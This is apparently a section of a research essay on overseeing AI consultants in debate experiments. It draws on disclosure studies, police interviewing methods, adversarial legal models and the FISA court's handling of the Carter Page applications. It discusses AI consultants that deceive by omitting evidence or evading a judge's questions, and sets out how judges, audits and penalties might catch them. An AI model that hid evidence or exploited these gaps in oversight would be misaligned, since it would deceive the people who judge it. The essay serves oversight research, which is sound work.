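The wording of a question also affects the answer. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, compared three kinds of question. A general question mentions no problem, a positive-assumption question assumes there is none, and a negative-assumption question assumes there is one. In their third experiment, a buyer asked the seller of a used iPod either "What can you tell me about it?", "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" or "What problems does it have?" The table gives the share of people who disclosed the problem.

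| Experiment | General question | Assumes no problem | Assumes a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad habits at work, 900 people online | 0% | 19% | 28% |
| Complaints by staff, 101 people face to face | 12% | 39% | 100% |
| Faulty iPod, 219 people by online chat | 8% | 61% | 89% |

The percentages in the first row are low partly because some people had no bad habit to admit. In the other two experiments, researchers gave everyone a problem to hide and a reason to hide it. In the second, participants played hiring managers at a firm whose junior staff had sued it and were still complaining, and they earned an extra dollar if the candidate took the job. In the third, sellers had an iPod that had twice frozen and lost all its music, and they kept 5% of the sale price.

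General questions let sellers talk about things other than the iPod's problems. When the buyer asked what they could say about the iPod, 93% of sellers mentioned at least one good feature, such as its memory or its case, compared with 23% when the buyer asked what problems it had.

These figures show how much the wording of a question can change what a buyer learns from a denial. Suppose half of all iPods are faulty and sellers of sound ones never report a fault. If a buyer asks a general question and hears nothing about a fault, the chance that the iPod is sound rises from 50% to only 52%. It rises to 72% after a question that assumes there is no problem, and to 90% after one that assumes there is a problem. The last figure is far better than what a consultancy judge could expect from a denial in the previous section's examples. However, it depends on the assumption that sellers of sound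 iPods never report a fault, because Minson and colleagues tested no sellers who had nothing to hide.

The judge in "The Cool War" also asked a negative-assumption question, and the consultant admitted the Cubans' arrest but withheld the planted invoice. A story can contain several pieces of contrary evidence, but the iPod had only one serious fault, so its seller could not admit a lesser one instead.

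A further difficulty is that these questions seem to have worked partly by making the buyer look knowledgeable and assertive. Minson and colleagues asked the iPod sellers to rate the buyer on a scale from 1 to 5. Sellers rated the buyer's knowledge at 2.3 after the general question, 3.2 after the question that assumed no problem and 3.7 after the question that assumed a problem. Ratings of assertiveness also rose, from 2.8 to 3.8. In the statistical analysis, perceived knowledge accounted for somewhat less than half of the difference in honesty between the general question and the two specific ones. Perceived assertiveness accounted for only about an eighth of the extra honesty produced by the question that assumed a problem.

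Sellers seem to have been more honest partly because they thought the buyer might already know. A consultant, however, knows that the judge has not read the story, so the judge can be as assertive as any buyer but can't plausibly hint at knowing a passage that only the consultant has seen.

### Interviewers who hold back evidence

Police interviewers often have some evidence before they question a suspect. American police typically open an interrogation by disclosing it, and some manuals recommend this. A guilty suspect can then build a story around the evidence. For example, if detectives say they found the suspect's fingerprints on a briefcase, the suspect can invent an innocent reason for touching it.

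Swedish psychologists developed a method called the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer questions the suspect before disclosing the evidence. The interviewer first asks the suspect to describe events in their own words, then asks specific questions related to the evidence. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the crime, for example, the interviewer asks whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove. The interviewer then discloses what the witness saw. Innocent suspects usually mention such facts freely because they see no reason to hide them, while guilty suspects tend to avoid or deny them. The interviewer can therefore compare the account with the evidence and doesn't need to judge the suspect's manner.

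In an experiment published in 2006, the psychologists gave 41 police trainees about three hours of training in the method and let another 41 interview as they liked. Each trainee read a case file and interviewed one mock suspect. The guilty suspects had stolen money from a briefcase in a shop. The innocent suspects had touched the same briefcase in the same shop for another reason, so the evidence was true of both groups.

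| | Trained interviewers | Untrained interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 85.4% | 56.1% |
| Truthful suspects believed | 85% | 57% |
| Lying suspects believed | 14% | 45% |

Training reduced trust in liars and increased trust in honest suspects, whereas general suspicion would have reduced trust in both. In the notation of the first section, h − d rose from about 12 points to 71. For human judges, it was 48 points in the New York consultancies and about 56 in Khan and colleagues' study. These figures are only roughly comparable, since the tasks have little in common and each percentage for truthful or lying suspects comes from about 20 interviews.

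An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that the timing of disclosure alone has a smaller effect. In it, 128 students watched recorded interviews and were right 61% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence at the end, and 42% when the interviewer disclosed it at the beginning. The trained police also planned their questions around the evidence and knew to look for contradictions.

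Later research supports the basic mechanism, though the size of its effect is in some doubt. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than early. But the review found signs that small studies were inflating some of the effects. In a 2024 experiment, late disclosure again produced more contradictions but did not get suspects to reveal more new information.

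That limitation would matter less in consultancy than in a police investigation. The judge has only two answers to choose from, so catching the consultant in one serious lie could be enough to decide between them, even if the questioning never revealed the decisive passage.

The judge's main problem is having no evidence to withhold. Every passage the judge knows came from the consultant, who knows this and can keep later answers consistent with it. Suppose the judge in "The Cool War" had seen the sentence in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in the stolen car, and the consultant didn't know. The judge could have asked what happened to the invoice, and the consultant would have had to tell the truth, evade a simple question or contradict a sentence the judge could quote.

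Researchers could test this by giving the judge a few random passages before the session without telling the consultant which ones. These would seldom include the decisive passage, the only one a careful consultant would lie about. But the consultant would not know which lies the judge could catch, and this uncertainty might discourage some lies.

### Lawyers with and without an opponent

Legal scholars have long argued over whether a court learns more from two opposing lawyers or from an investigation led by a neutral official. Defenders of the adversarial system claim that a lawyer representing one side will look harder for facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested that claim in a laboratory. Participants played lawyers and gathered facts about a case, either for one client against an opponent or for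 both sides. The researchers controlled how many facts favoured each side.

Having a client made the lawyers search harder mainly when the early facts went against that client. A lawyer with a strong case had no reason to keep looking. The weaker side's extra searching made the evidence that reached the court look more evenly balanced than the facts were.

Both effects may have counterparts in the debates about stories. The debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write, and judges in debates tended to be underconfident. An opponent who works hard to make a false answer plausible may leave the judge less certain of the true one, even when the verdict is right. Neither observation is a direct test of either effect.

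In a 2000 experiment, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues compared two legal systems, one in which the judge leads the questioning and one in which the parties argue against each other. Each case had a hidden fact that could decide it. Questioning by the judge revealed the fact more often when only one party knew it, but argument between the parties did better when the other party had some clue to it.

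The experiment suggests that debate's advantage depends on giving the opponent access to the evidence. The first result appears to favour questioning in consultancy, where only the consultant knows the contrary passage. In debate, the second debater has also read the whole story, which tells them much more than a clue would. An opponent who had not read it would mostly be a more hostile questioner.

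### When nobody produces the fact

Sometimes neither adversarial nor judge-led proceedings uncover the decisive fact, and the judge has to decide what to infer from silence. The economist Hyun Song Shin predicted that the two systems should treat such cases differently. His 1998 model compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two interested parties. Block and Parker (2000) tested his prediction in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, using data from both kinds of proceedings.

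A simplified example shows why silence can mean more when it comes from a party to a dispute. Suppose two firms, A and B, are equally likely to be right. When A is right, it can prove it 80% of the time. When B is right, it can prove it 20% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds the proof 50% of the time, the average of the two rates, and otherwise guesses, so the arbitrator is wrong in 25% of cases.

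An arbitrator who hears both firms can rule against A whenever neither proves its case, because A would probably have had proof if it were right. The ruling is wrong only when A is right and has no proof, which happens in ½ × 20% = 10% of cases. The arbitrator can treat the better-informed firm's failure to offer proof as evidence against it, whereas an investigator who finds nothing learns only that the search failed.

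If both firms could prove a good case half the time, the two procedures in this example would each be wrong 25% of the time. In Shin's full model, by contrast, hearing the parties is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are.

Other models are less favourable to using opposing parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two systems. In the first, each party presents only its most favourable piece of evidence, and the court bases its estimate on those two extremes. In the second, a neutral investigator averages a sample of all the evidence. The parties are better informed but the investigator is neutral, and neither system is always better.

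The answer can go either way for a statistical reason: an opponent helps a court less when each side's best evidence is extreme only by chance. Suppose there are five estimates of a loss, and opposing sides present the highest and the lowest. If the estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range, the midpoint between those two estimates the true loss with about 29% less variance than the average of all five. If the estimates follow a bell curve, where extreme values are rare and erratic, the midpoint has about 30% more variance than the average.

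Economists have also considered parties who can exaggerate at some cost to themselves. In one such model, a party exaggerates less when the other side also testifies, because the arbitrator then gives each party's testimony less weight.

None of these models includes a judge as badly placed as the one in consultancy. The neutral investigators in Shin's comparison and in Kobayashi and Froeb's can look at the evidence directly, while a consultancy judge can only question an advocate that is trying to win. The nearest legal equivalent is a hearing at which only one party appears.

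### A court that hears only the government

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court holds such hearings routinely. It decides whether the government may secretly monitor people in the United States suspected of working for a foreign power. The target can't know about the application, so nobody argues against it. The judge and the court's staff can question the government's lawyers and ask for more information, so the procedure is fairly close to interactive consultancy.

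The court relies on a duty of candour to make up for the missing opponent. Government lawyers must tell the judge all the important facts they know, including those that weaken their case. Under an FBI accuracy procedure, an agent also keeps a file with a supporting document for each fact in the application.

In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported on the applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court had approved the surveillance in October 2016 and renewed it three times in 2017. The Inspector General found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

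One omission closely resembled those in the reading task. The application cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as a reason to suspect him. It left out that another US agency had approved him as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and that he had told that agency about some of those meetings. The contacts with the Russian officers were real, but the omitted facts gave them a more innocent explanation.

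Before the last renewal, the FBI agent who would have to swear to the application asked whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer then altered an email to describe Page as "not a source" and sent it to the agent. The lawyer pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement. This is only one incident, but it follows the pattern Schweitzer and Croson found, in which people who are asked a direct question lie about what they would otherwise have omitted.

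The accuracy procedure had the same weakness as verified quotes. A file that supports every statement in an application can show that the statements are accurate, but not that the application is complete. The procedure often failed to ensure even accuracy. In 2020, the Inspector General sampled 29 other applications, could not review four because the files were missing, and found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in all of the other 25. The Justice Department later judged few of those errors to be material.

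The Inspector General's staff, rather than judges asking better questions, discovered the omissions in Page's case. They examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, long after the surveillance had ended. Unlike the court, they had access to the evidence without going through the people who had written the application.

Congress had already given the court outside advisers in 2015, creating a panel of at least five people with security clearance whom judges can ask for an independent view. Judges must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they consider it inappropriate. Most applications depend instead on facts about one person, as in Page's case, in which no adviser took part. An adviser also has no client and sees only part of the government's files, so they can raise doubts about an application but cannot supply the missing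 fact.

This case shows that a duty to disclose, trained lawyers and judges free to ask questions can all fail together when nobody with access to the evidence wants the other side to win. A single case can't show how often one-sided hearings go wrong, and investigators chose this one for its political importance.

### Penalties, documents and copies

Consultants and human advocates leave things out for the same reason, and a listener without access has the same trouble noticing. But people usually have something to lose by lying. Many dislike lying or being seen as liars, witnesses can go to prison for perjury, and lawyers can lose their licences. These deterrents may explain why 89% of the iPod sellers admitted the fault when asked what problems the iPod had, even though doing so could reduce their bonus.

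Khan and colleagues' consultant faced no penalty for a lie that the judge missed. But some models resist deceiving people because of their training, as Claude did in the New York pilots with computer code. Questioning looks more effective against these models than it would against a model without that resistance, so results from human interviews probably overstate what the same questions would achieve against a consultant that readily deceives.

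Developers could penalise the consultant during training for hiding evidence. Suppose an auditor reads the full story after 5% of sessions and always recognises a serious omission. A consultant that weighs the risk of a penalty against the gain from hiding evidence would then disclose it only if the penalty were more than 20 times that gain. This works for stories because an auditor can read them. On questions where no person can find the missing evidence, developers would have nothing to base the penalty on.

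Courts can also compel people to produce documents. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other before the trial, and a judge can punish a refusal. In consultancy, the judge can ask for the text between two quotes, but the consultant decides whether to provide it. In "Muck Man", the judge had to ask several times to get seven missing words.

The platform could easily take that decision away from the consultant by supplying the text at any position the judge named. A dishonest consultant could then no longer delay or give a partial answer. The judge would still need to know where to look, but could quickly and reliably follow up quotes the consultant had already used.

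An overseer of AI also has options that a court doesn't. Participants in the *Confirmation bias* experiment caught some contradictions by erasing a chatbot's memory of its last answer and asking again, which a judge can't do with a witness. An AI developer can also add an opponent by showing the same evidence to a second copy of the model and telling it to argue for the other answer, whereas the surveillance court can't invite the target's lawyer without giving away the secret.
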